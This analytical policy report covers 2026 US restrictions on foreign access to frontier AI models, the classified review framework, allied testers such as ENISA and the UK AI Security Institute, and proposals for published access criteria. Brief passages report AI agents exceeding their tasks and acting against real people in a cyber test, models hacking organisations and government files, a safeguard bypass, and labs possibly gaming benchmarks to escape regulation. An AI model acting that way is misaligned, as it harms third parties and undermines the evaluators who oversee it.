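US export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. The "deemed export" rule applies when someone in the United States releases "technology" or source code to a foreign person, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technical designs to an Indian colleague at the next desk, the rule treats this as an export to India, because the colleague could take the knowledge home. A US citizen or permanent resident doesn't count as foreign, whatever their country of birth.

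Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence. The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a 2018 statute that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation covering items at risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

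Both grounds are open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries and users, but the letter required a licence for all foreigners. People who use Fable 5 remotely receive its answers, not its weights or code, and Commerce's advice on cloud services, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, had left such use outside export control. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

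Commerce's best argument rests on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If training on enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, access starts to resemble a transfer of the technology. But according to the Harvard essay, the rules already address a similar case. Giving a foreigner inside the United States the version of a program that computers run is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. The distillation argument is therefore weak as a reading of the current rules, though it may be a good reason to change them.

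For companies, the broad reading covers much more than people typing questions. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warned that it might also cover a foreign contractor using an internal tool that sends requests to the model in the background.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The ban ended a week later, so the court may never have to decide the issue. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control office, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the action and were not legally required to. By contrast, the executive order of ten days earlier had directed the NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency,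 when designating a model.

Commerce had a more uniform option. Mayer Brown points out that the department could have published a temporary control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would have known what level of capability concerned the government.

### The framework of August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. The next day officials went through it with a group of companies and told them it would stay private. The tests and thresholds are classified, but The Next Web reported that the framework itself is not, so the White House could publish it without declassifying anything.

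Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit nearly final models.

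The order bases designation on a model's cyber capabilities, whether or not its developer publishes the weights, but the framework leaves open models out and disclaims any restriction on them after release. An open model would therefore avoid the review that an equally capable closed model would face, even though nobody can recall an open model, while the developer of a closed one can cut off a customer. One defence is that staged access hardly works once anyone can download a model, but that doesn't justify skipping testing before release, when the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

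The order provides for joint selection of trusted partners, but the public has no application form, eligibility rules or named office to contact. In August, it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

By 10 September the White House had still not released the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The companies promised audits and internal controls, and in October Trump set up a task force to report within 120 days. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). For example, each company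 is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. These commitments cover how developers oversee their models, while the June order and the unpublished framework still govern the choice of trusted partners.

### Does the government dictate access?

CNBC reported in July that the White House was dictating access, which went further than the order. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed CNBC's report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their partner lists. One of CNBC's sources said a new programme called Gold Eagle would give that approval.

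The order required a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair, and the White House (2026) presented Gold Eagle as that clearinghouse. The order makes selecting users a separate task. If CNBC's source is right, officials have given Gold Eagle a power that the order did not assign it.

The White House denies that it approves releases and says that companies take part voluntarily. This denial and the account it disputes could both be accurate, because a government could leave a developer free to release a model and still decide which customers get it early.

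The record for June clearly supports CNBC's sources. Commerce chose which organisations could return to Mythos 5, and Anthropic referred to the government's "approval". On the day the ban ended, the law no longer required a licence, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on restoring access for the rest of Glasswing, including its foreign members. OpenAI had received no public order, but it held back GPT-5.6 until the administration agreed to a broad launch.

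The evidence for a standing approval system is weaker. It comes largely from two unnamed people, and a developer may consult officials because it values their information. But the Center for American Progress is probably right that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. A company that has seen a competitor lose its newest product overnight will find it hard to refuse a request. Taking part is legally voluntary, but the penalty for refusing is uncertain and could be severe.

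### Nationality as a criterion

Nationality is a rough indicator of some risks. A foreign government can press its citizens to hand over what they know, sometimes by threatening relatives at home. American courts also have less power over people abroad. A ban on foreigners is quick to write and doesn't require intelligence on individual users.

Those risks vary greatly between countries, but the June letter applied the same restrictions to Canadians and Russians. Under the AUKUS exemption, an approved repair firm in Adelaide could already import many American military parts without a licence, yet its Australian staff would have needed one to use Fable 5. A Chinese citizen with US permanent residence would not have needed a licence to use it.

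Nationality also had little to do with the problem that prompted the letter. A prompt that gets past a model's filters works for every user. An American criminal could have used the Amazon technique without breaking the new rule, and a foreign spy could have used a stolen American account.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme has 900 American users and 100 foreign ones. Each American has a 0.1% chance of leaking or misusing the model in a year, and each foreigner has a 0.3% chance. Americans would then cause an expected 0.9 incidents a year and foreigners 0.3, for a total of 1.2. Excluding the foreigners would prevent only a quarter of the incidents, even though each foreigner is three times as risky as an American. The programme would also lose the repairs that the foreigners make to software Americans use.

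That last harm could be large, because much of the software in American hospitals and banks has foreign authors. If a German volunteer who maintains a widely used open-source library can't search it with the best model, her American users stay exposed to flaws she would have fixed. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, who may have included some of the people best placed to repair the filter.

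The exemption of 26 June partly corrected this. A German employee of an approved American bank could use Mythos 5, but the volunteer still could not. Officials had in effect accepted that a foreign user could be safe enough if an employer had vetted them. Access then depended mainly on whether a person's employer was on the list.

### Secret criteria and incumbents

The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them and escape designation. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, similarly told Axios that laboratories might "game" benchmarks to get around regulation (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). The tests may also show which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026)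 accepts that some of the secrecy may be unavoidable.

This does not justify hiding how companies become trusted partners. A university keeps its exam questions secret but still publishes its entry requirements. The government could likewise publish requirements, such as certain security controls, a role in running important systems and enough staff to make repairs, without revealing its tests. In October, Anthropic published requirements of this kind for a model the government had considered dangerous enough to restrict.

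The secrecy favours companies that already deal with Washington. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework, and Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks while officials prepared the June order. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller laboratories have complained. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published. Developers of open models were largely left out of the preview.

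For developers, this advantage is limited. A small laboratory whose model falls below the threshold can release it at once, while OpenAI may wait 30 days or more. A small laboratory whose model is close to the threshold is worse off, because it cannot tell whether to plan for a delay. Companies that might use the models probably lose more. A bank that becomes a trusted partner can fix its systems weeks before a competitor, and a security company can have a product ready for the day the model goes on general sale.

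Secrecy may also weaken the review, which is voluntary and can find dangers only in models that companies submit. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies that officials did not brief may decide not to take part because they know too little about the review.

### Should officials choose the customers?

Governments often know things that developers do not, such as which power companies a foreign intelligence service has hacked. A developer choosing partners without this information might overlook the most endangered network or admit a firm that spies had already compromised. A developer may also favor its best customers, while officials have no product to sell.

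The same discretion can serve political ends. Londoño, of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, supported much of the June order but told PBS that giving the NSA's director so much freedom was a "dangerous precedent". He said the government could use that freedom against companies it was clashing with, and named Anthropic. The ban came ten days after the order, when Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

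The ban was not necessarily retaliation. Amazon's report provides another explanation, and the administration also restrained OpenAI, though by request rather than by order. That difference may reflect timing, since OpenAI had not yet launched its model. But officials explained so little that nobody outside the government can rule out favouritism. It would be easier to check for favouritism if officials gave a written reason for each refusal, which cleared members of Congress could read if it contained secrets.

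Officials also want time to repair the government's own systems before attackers have an equally capable model. The June order told the agencies responsible for military and other national-security networks to prioritise their cyber defence within 30 days. Early access helps with this, and few people would object to the government protecting its networks first. But 30 days is short for flaws in software that someone else maintains, since maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a reported flaw. The need to repair government systems also justifies a head start only for the government, and does not help decide which bank or hospital should come next.

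The head start may be shrinking. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web. Sacks, who had called Fable's release reckless in June, now warned that America would lose the AI race "if we bog ourselves down". One benchmark does not show that Kimi K3 can hack as well as Mythos 5, but delaying American models achieves less each time a comparable foreign model is released.

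### Reversals within weeks

Policy towards one model changed three times in 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the approach volatile and damaging to global safety and governance. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

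Reversing a mistaken ban quickly is still better than leaving it in place, and Anthropic did change its filter before the ban ended. The more serious fault is that nobody had decided beforehand how bad a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic argued that if any narrow bypass were enough, developers could hardly release new models. It has since proposed scoring each bypass on four things: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the Amazon technique would have scored low on added capability. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that discourages bans, so an independent body should set the thresholds.

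The reversals also undermined the administration's effort to sell American AI abroad. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) contrasted the ban with that goal and noted that other countries increasingly want their own AI. A foreign hospital or ministry that relies on an American model now has to consider that the US government could withdraw it from all foreign users in a single evening.

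## Allied governments' access: ENISA, the UK AI Security Institute and the Five Eyes

An alliance with the United States did not guarantee access to the most capable American AI models in 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Claude Mythos from April, but in September Anthropic withheld a newer version, and the White House asked developers to delay Britain's access to later models too. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos five months after Anthropic announced it.

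ENISA and AISI wanted the models for different purposes. ENISA helps governments and companies in the EU defend their networks, and Mythos could find flaws for them to repair. AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, tests models to learn what they can do and how well their safeguards work.

A government asking for access can claim that it is secure enough to keep the model from leaking, that it contributes something useful, such as test results or data on attacks, or that it is politically close to the supplier. Security and contribution are matters of merit, while closeness is grounds for a strategic exception unless it is also evidence of security, as it may be when the two countries already keep each other's secrets.

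### ENISA's wait for Mythos

The UK AI Security Institute was the only organisation outside the United States among the first Mythos partners, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). After several weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the European Commission access for ENISA at a meeting in San Francisco in late May. ENISA was to join Project Glasswing and use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*.

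The two sides had not yet agreed terms when the Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* reported that one open question was how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos. An agency that uses a model on a developer's servers to look for flaws has to send the developer code and details of its networks. The arrangement therefore required ENISA to trust Anthropic with its secrets and Anthropic to trust ENISA with the model.

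The US banned foreign users on 12 June, so the EU lost the access it had been promised only days earlier, as Chatham House noted. On 1 July, the day after the ban ended, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said he looked forward to "intensifying" the talks. In the meantime, the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, according to an Axios report that Ya Libnan reprinted.

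On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and "is testing it now". *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, attributes the delay to both the American restrictions and disagreement over the type and scope of ENISA's access. The ban explains only part of the wait, since it lasted 18 days and about 15 weeks passed between offer and delivery. However, foreign institutions' access remained uncertain after the ban ended.

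By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and the Commission said ENISA would not get it. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, so it could at least compare two leading models, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). ENISA seems to have obtained Mythos 5 by negotiation, since Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, not a legal power. BDM links the access to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, on models that pose systemic risks, but Article 55 sets duties for developers.

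### AISI's voluntary arrangements

AISI has no legal right to test models either. It evaluates them before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, and it had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers get expert help in return. AISI works with them to find and fix weaknesses before many people use a model, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In April 2024 AISI and its American counterpart agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to a notice on AISI's website.

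In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This was unusually open, since in a January answer the government had declined to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute was testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under that policy, outsiders may learn that a developer has withheld a model only if somebody tells the press.

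Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) access before launch, the Financial Times reported. According to the newspaper, no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI in this way, and comparable US organisations had access. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic's announcement said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". This restriction does not fully explain the decision, because AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 when that model was also limited to selected American organisations. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong asks why 5.1 was treated differently.

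AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quotes him as saying AISI could test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

His argument is reasonable for estimating what AI can do in general, since a model from one leading company gives a fair idea of what its competitors will soon achieve. It does not work for safeguards. Each developer builds its own, so a test of OpenAI's filters does not show whether Anthropic's can be bypassed.

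### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early access to Mythos, Fable and Astra is consistent with that claim, since American agencies may have seen each of them first. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* pointed out that the June executive order already provided for the government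 to preview models before any other trusted partner.

Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, relaying Politico's article, reports that the request had no stated legal force, but that the companies had to choose between refusing AISI and annoying the White House. The British government played down the effect, saying in a statement quoted in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* that it was still working closely with Washington and both companies, and that no country could tackle the risks alone.

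On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). It credited the reversal to lobbying by Narayan (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access, and said that a recent summit with King Charles had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. He was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. But when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on foreign technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

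| Model | ENISA | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Offered in late May, lost in June | Among the first partners |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Access confirmed on 10 September | Tested |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | No access as of 10 September | Not tested before release |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Testing by 11 September | Tested before release |

On 1 December AISI published cybersecurity test results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. It plans to run the same test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI will need those companies' cooperation as long as testing remains voluntary.

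### What the decisions rested on

Few of the decisions came with a full public explanation, so the last column below is partly inference.

| Decision | Public explanation | Claim that fits best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic includes AISI, April | AISI could identify risks in advance | Contribution |
| Anthropic offers ENISA access, May | Talks with the Commission | Unclear |
| US bans all foreign users, June | A security concern, without details | None, since the ban ignored differences between allies |
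| Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1 from AISI, September | Access limited to US organisations | None, if nationality was the reason |
| White House asks for US tests first, September | US systems should be secure first | None, since it made no finding about Britain |
| White House withdraws the request, October | Talks between the governments | Closeness |

AISI seems to have become an early Mythos partner because of its skill. Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes along with Britain, but neither was among the partners Info.sk described. ENISA could plausibly contribute too, by passing warnings to defenders across the EU. But the Commission had also lobbied hard, and Anthropic declined to comment when ENISA got access, so it is unclear whether ENISA's usefulness or the Commission's pressure persuaded the company.

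Politics best explains the October reversal. Britain's testing skills did not change in the three weeks after the White House asked developers to hold models back in September. The only change visible to the public was that ministers had lobbied for access.

Security is a rival explanation. In August AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in response. It then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed how it designed them. On 1 October, ten days before news of the reversal, it announced that it could resume most of its work.

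The dates fit, and a developer would have had good reason to withhold a model while those tests were suspended. But the official who spoke to Politico justified the request by the companies' nationality and the need to protect US systems, not by AISI's conduct. American developers had also had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations, and OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Under a uniform security test, testers in both countries would have had to answer the same questions.

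US and British lawmakers have struggled to follow these decisions. In August, US senators complained in *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that Commerce and Anthropic had settled the June dispute "outside of public view". Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote on 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, and then offered a date when members were away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

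### What a late test costs

AISI's results of 1 December show what an outside evaluator can add. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional research company, with help from a US security company and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Unlike AISI's earlier tests, it had no deliberately planted route for an attacker. A model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details for the company's Windows systems, and had to take control of the research department's systems without human help.

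GPT-6.2 Astra passed the UK's hardest cybersecurity test in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra also passed in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The UK AI Security Institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass.

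The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. No human defenders were watching, one Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models also ran without their usual safeguards. The results therefore do not show that the public could use Astra to break into a well-defended company. The jump between model generations is still informative, because all three models faced the same kind of network.

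The NCSC used the results to warn British organisations, advising them to take old systems offline and to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Every week that AISI waits for a model delays such warnings, while attackers may already be using something similar.

Delay also matters to the developer, which can change a model's safeguards most easily before release. In a hypothetical case, the US government reviews a new model for 30 days before the developer's first partners receive it, and AISI needs 20 days for its own tests. If AISI waits for the US review to end, it finishes on day 50, after partners have used the model for 20 days. If it starts at the same time as the US review, it finishes on day 20, and the developer has ten days to fix any problems before partners get the model.

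Without special access, AISI can still buy an ordinary account once a model is on general sale. But it usually needs the developer to switch off the model's filters to measure what the model could do if someone got around them. AISI cannot buy even an ordinary account for a model like Mythos 5.1, which the public cannot use.

If the British see a model later, the US government may lose little, because its agencies run their own tests. Everyone else would lose more, because the American benchmarking process is classified, whereas AISI published its method, results and a long list of caveats. Chatham House argues that excluding foreign institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared crisis, such as a financial crash caused by AI.

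### What an early foreign copy could risk

The danger depends on whether the developer sends the model's weights abroad, where it cannot recall them, or lets foreign testers use the model on the developer's servers. Remote access is enough for most evaluation, so early testing does not require sending a copy to another country.

Giving allied governments access for testing carries risks. Testers often use a version without safeguards, which would be more useful to a thief than the public product. Their results can describe new ways to attack unpatched software. An allied government might also keep a flaw secret so that its own spies can use it. American officials have reason to take that possibility seriously, since Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos against adversaries.

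A test can also get out of control, as AISI's did in August. Adding evaluators creates more test networks where someone could make a mistake. This is a reason to inspect those networks before granting access, but it applies equally to evaluators in the United States.

Withholding a model from AISI while the US government repairs its own systems helps only if the British testers would leak what they found, misuse it or lose control of the model. Otherwise, they might speed up the repairs, because British and American offices run much of the same software and a flaw that AISI reports to Microsoft gets fixed for both.

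The official's reasoning also fits Mythos 5.1 poorly. Anthropic had already released the model to a group of US organisations when AISI had no access to it. The government could have finished its review by then, though repairs to American systems may have taken longer. If the aim was only to give the United States a head start, officials could have set an end date.

### The Commission and the UAE

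The European Commission wanted access without giving Washington a say over EU law. In July an EU delegation was in the United States to plan technology talks, which were expected to cover frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier said that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The Trump administration had long criticised Europe's AI rules. The Axios report does not mention an American offer of access to models in exchange for weaker regulation, but the Commission evidently wanted to rule out such a deal.

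The Commission's refusal makes sense. A law's effect on American companies has no bearing on whether ENISA can keep a model safe, and a concession would invite further demands with each new model. But refusing leaves the EU with less to offer if Washington treats access as a political favour. Cooperation elsewhere did not bring quick access either. The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI, in late June and still waited until September for Mythos.

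The United Arab Emirates wanted to help set the rules. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should be included, so that countries apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". Governments that help write a rule are more likely to enforce it, and they may know of practical problems that officials in Washington have missed. But the UAE would itself be judged by the standard. A partner could reasonably advise on the criteria, provided that someone else decides whether it meets them.

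The Commission was defending its right to legislate, and Sharaf was asking for influence over a standard the UAE would then have to follow, so neither position depends on an alliance in the usual sense.

### Priority for the Five Eyes

In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, proposed a more exclusive arrangement in which the United States would give Australia and its other Five Eyes partners priority access to its most capable AI tools. The Five Eyes countries, which share intelligence, are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, a machine-assisted rewrite of an Australian press report, she considered it wrong to withhold Mythos from countries whose help the United States relies on. She also wanted Western countries to build on a common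 set of AI software.

David Wroe of the Australian organisation Good Ancestors welcomed her proposal. He also understood why American companies and officials were cautious about access to such powerful tools. He suggested that the United States spread its risks by building AI infrastructure in other trusted countries, including Australia.

The Five Eyes can more credibly claim to be secure than most groups of allies, because their intelligence agencies already protect one another's secrets. This is much weaker evidence that a hospital in Auckland or a bank in Toronto is secure. Australia and Britain have also passed the test the United States set for AUKUS, but that test covered military goods and technical data, not the security of AI laboratories.

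Five Eyes membership is an equally rough guide to what a country can contribute. Britain has AISI, which agreed in May to share research findings and testing methods with its Australian counterpart, according to AISI's blog. Other members may have less to offer than France or Germany, whose engineers maintain software that Americans use. Giving the whole group priority would create a separate category, with access based on a partnership formed for intelligence work long before these models existed.

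A narrower version would be easier to defend. The United States could use Five Eyes membership to speed up security checks, without lowering the standard, for agencies that already handle its secrets, then give the same checks to qualified bodies elsewhere.

Trahan cannot grant access herself, but she has been working with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, on AI legislation, and her party won a majority in the House in November. She thought the administration's position might shift as a result.

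Australia has another reason to want information early. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. A country affected by an American test has a strong claim to a prompt warning, whether or not it is an ally, and the developer can warn it without handing over the model.

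## Proposals for published access criteria

By late 2026, both developers and US officials had chosen who could use the strongest AI models, often without publishing their reasons. Researchers have proposed several ways to replace these choices with published criteria. Most agree that access to a dangerous model should depend on stated conditions, but they disagree about who should apply them. They also pay little attention to politically important applicants that don't meet the conditions.

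### Structured access and differential access

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages and shared it with selected partners first. RUSI sees this as a precedent for today's restricted releases. Shevlane (2022) described the general approach in *Structured Access*. The developer keeps the system on its own servers and lets people use it remotely. The developer has to restrict what users do with the system and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the software, and both are easier if users never have a copy.

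Developers can use structured access to enforce limits, but they still have to decide which users should face which limits. Differential access is an attempt to guide that decision in cybersecurity. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, introduced the term in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) to describe shaping access to AI so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The report criticises developers for judging a capability by its harmful uses without asking which defenders could safely adopt it. Attackers may get similar tools anyway, by stealing a model or waiting for open models to catch up, so refusing everyone can leave defenders worse off.

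### How IAPS would choose defenders

The developer first rates its model's cyber skill on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's overall rating is its highest score in any area. The developer then promotes access for weak models, manages it for stronger ones, and denies it by default for the most dangerous, though a few defenders would still get it.

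*Asymmetry by Design* sorts defenders by maturity, meaning how securely and competently they could use the model, and criticality, meaning how much depends on them. Every applicant for advanced capabilities should meet a baseline:

- moderately good security and no history of malicious behaviour
- no major regulatory violations
- a way to oversee how staff use the model
- a record of resolving security incidents

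Keystone defenders, such as the makers of operating systems, score high on both measures and get almost unrestricted use in the report's sample tiers. Smaller trusted organisations could write code proving that a flaw is exploitable, but could not get a detailed plan for attacking a named target. The ordinary safeguards would still apply to everyone else.

Applicants get no credit for alliances under these criteria. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre appears among the keystone defenders, next to the US National Security Agency, because of the work it does. Geopolitics can only count against applicants, and does so if their location, owners or suppliers tie them to an adversarial country.

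The proposal is less clear about important organisations with poor security, such as many power and water operators. They are a first priority for access, yet many would fail the baseline. One of the report's four sample schemes offers a solution: whoever runs a very powerful model tests other organisations' defences for them, so a water company would learn its weaknesses without using the model.

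The developer makes every decision, guided by considerations "rather than rigid rules", so a company could follow the whole process and still favour a partner. Two later papers by people who have worked at IAPS give the government a larger role. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) calls for a publicly backed effort to decide which defenders need help first, because they serve many customers or because their failure would do the most damage. *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* (Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt) proposes a federal task force and agreements with developers that would also cover future models. Those agreements would serve US agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators, but the memo contains no terms for allied governments.

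### An outside regulator

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, prompted a more radical proposal to take the final say over access away from developers. Its author argues that a company that can decide whose infrastructure gets protected first has geopolitical power and should accept the obligations that come with it. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies have a responsibility not to contribute to abuses, even those committed by others. On this view, a developer that knowingly armed a government planning a coup would share the blame.

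The author considers the resilience of democracies as a criterion and finds that it quickly raises questions no company should answer, such as which states are democratic enough, which side to supply in a disputed country, and when a backsliding ally should lose access. A narrower rule, access for credible defenders, has the same problem. An American company may think first of the firms that run infrastructure for Americans, while citizens of another country may trust their own cyber agency more.

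The proposal therefore has four parts:

- An external body sets criteria, and every access decision has to be justified against them.
- An independent, democratically accountable body regulates the decisions.
- No developer decides alone who gets the most advanced capabilities.
- AISI gets mandatory access to the most advanced models. It can refer one to a regulator with the power to block public release until cyber defences catch up.

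This is a good case for accountability, but it doesn't show that a regulator would find the questions easier. An American regulator would answer to American voters, so Germany or Kenya would have no more say than before. The outline also doesn't specify whether an ally could be given access without meeting the standard.

### Due process and guarantees for allies

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may review dangerous models before release and proposes rules for the process. She wants officials to publish the eligibility criteria for the list of approved organisations, which she put at roughly 100 in August. Each review would have a time limit, and the developer could release the model if time ran out. Officials would have to choose one of five outcomes, from "proceed" to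 restriction under a named legal authority, and give written reasons. Developers could appeal to another government authority.

She doesn't propose specific eligibility criteria or discuss whether allies should face different ones. She proposes a right of appeal for developers, but a bank left off the list would need one just as much.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the United States will offer different countries different versions of its AI systems, and recommends agreeing on terms of access with allies before improvised restrictions become permanent. Allies would learn what determines their level of access, when Washington could restrict it, and what protection they had against sudden withdrawal. In return, those with better access would commit to common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting, controls on end users and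 limits on passing the technology on.

The guarantees matter because few countries have an alternative. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that building sovereign AI is only partly feasible for all but a handful of states. The US has an interest in the guarantees too, because its bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications, as Ferren points out in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. But the allied framework doesn't specify how good an ally's security has to be at the start, or what happens if an ally promises to meet the common standards and then fails to meet them.

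### Where the proposals differ

| Proposal | Who decides | What the criteria examine | Position of allies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Differential access (IAPS) | The developer | The organisation and its intended role | No preference, but ties to adversaries count against an applicant |
| Outside regulator | An independent public body | For an external body to set | Not settled |
| Due process (De Mooy) | US officials under published rules | For officials to publish | Not discussed |
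| Allied framework | The US government, on terms agreed with allies | The country and its commitments | Better access in return for security duties |

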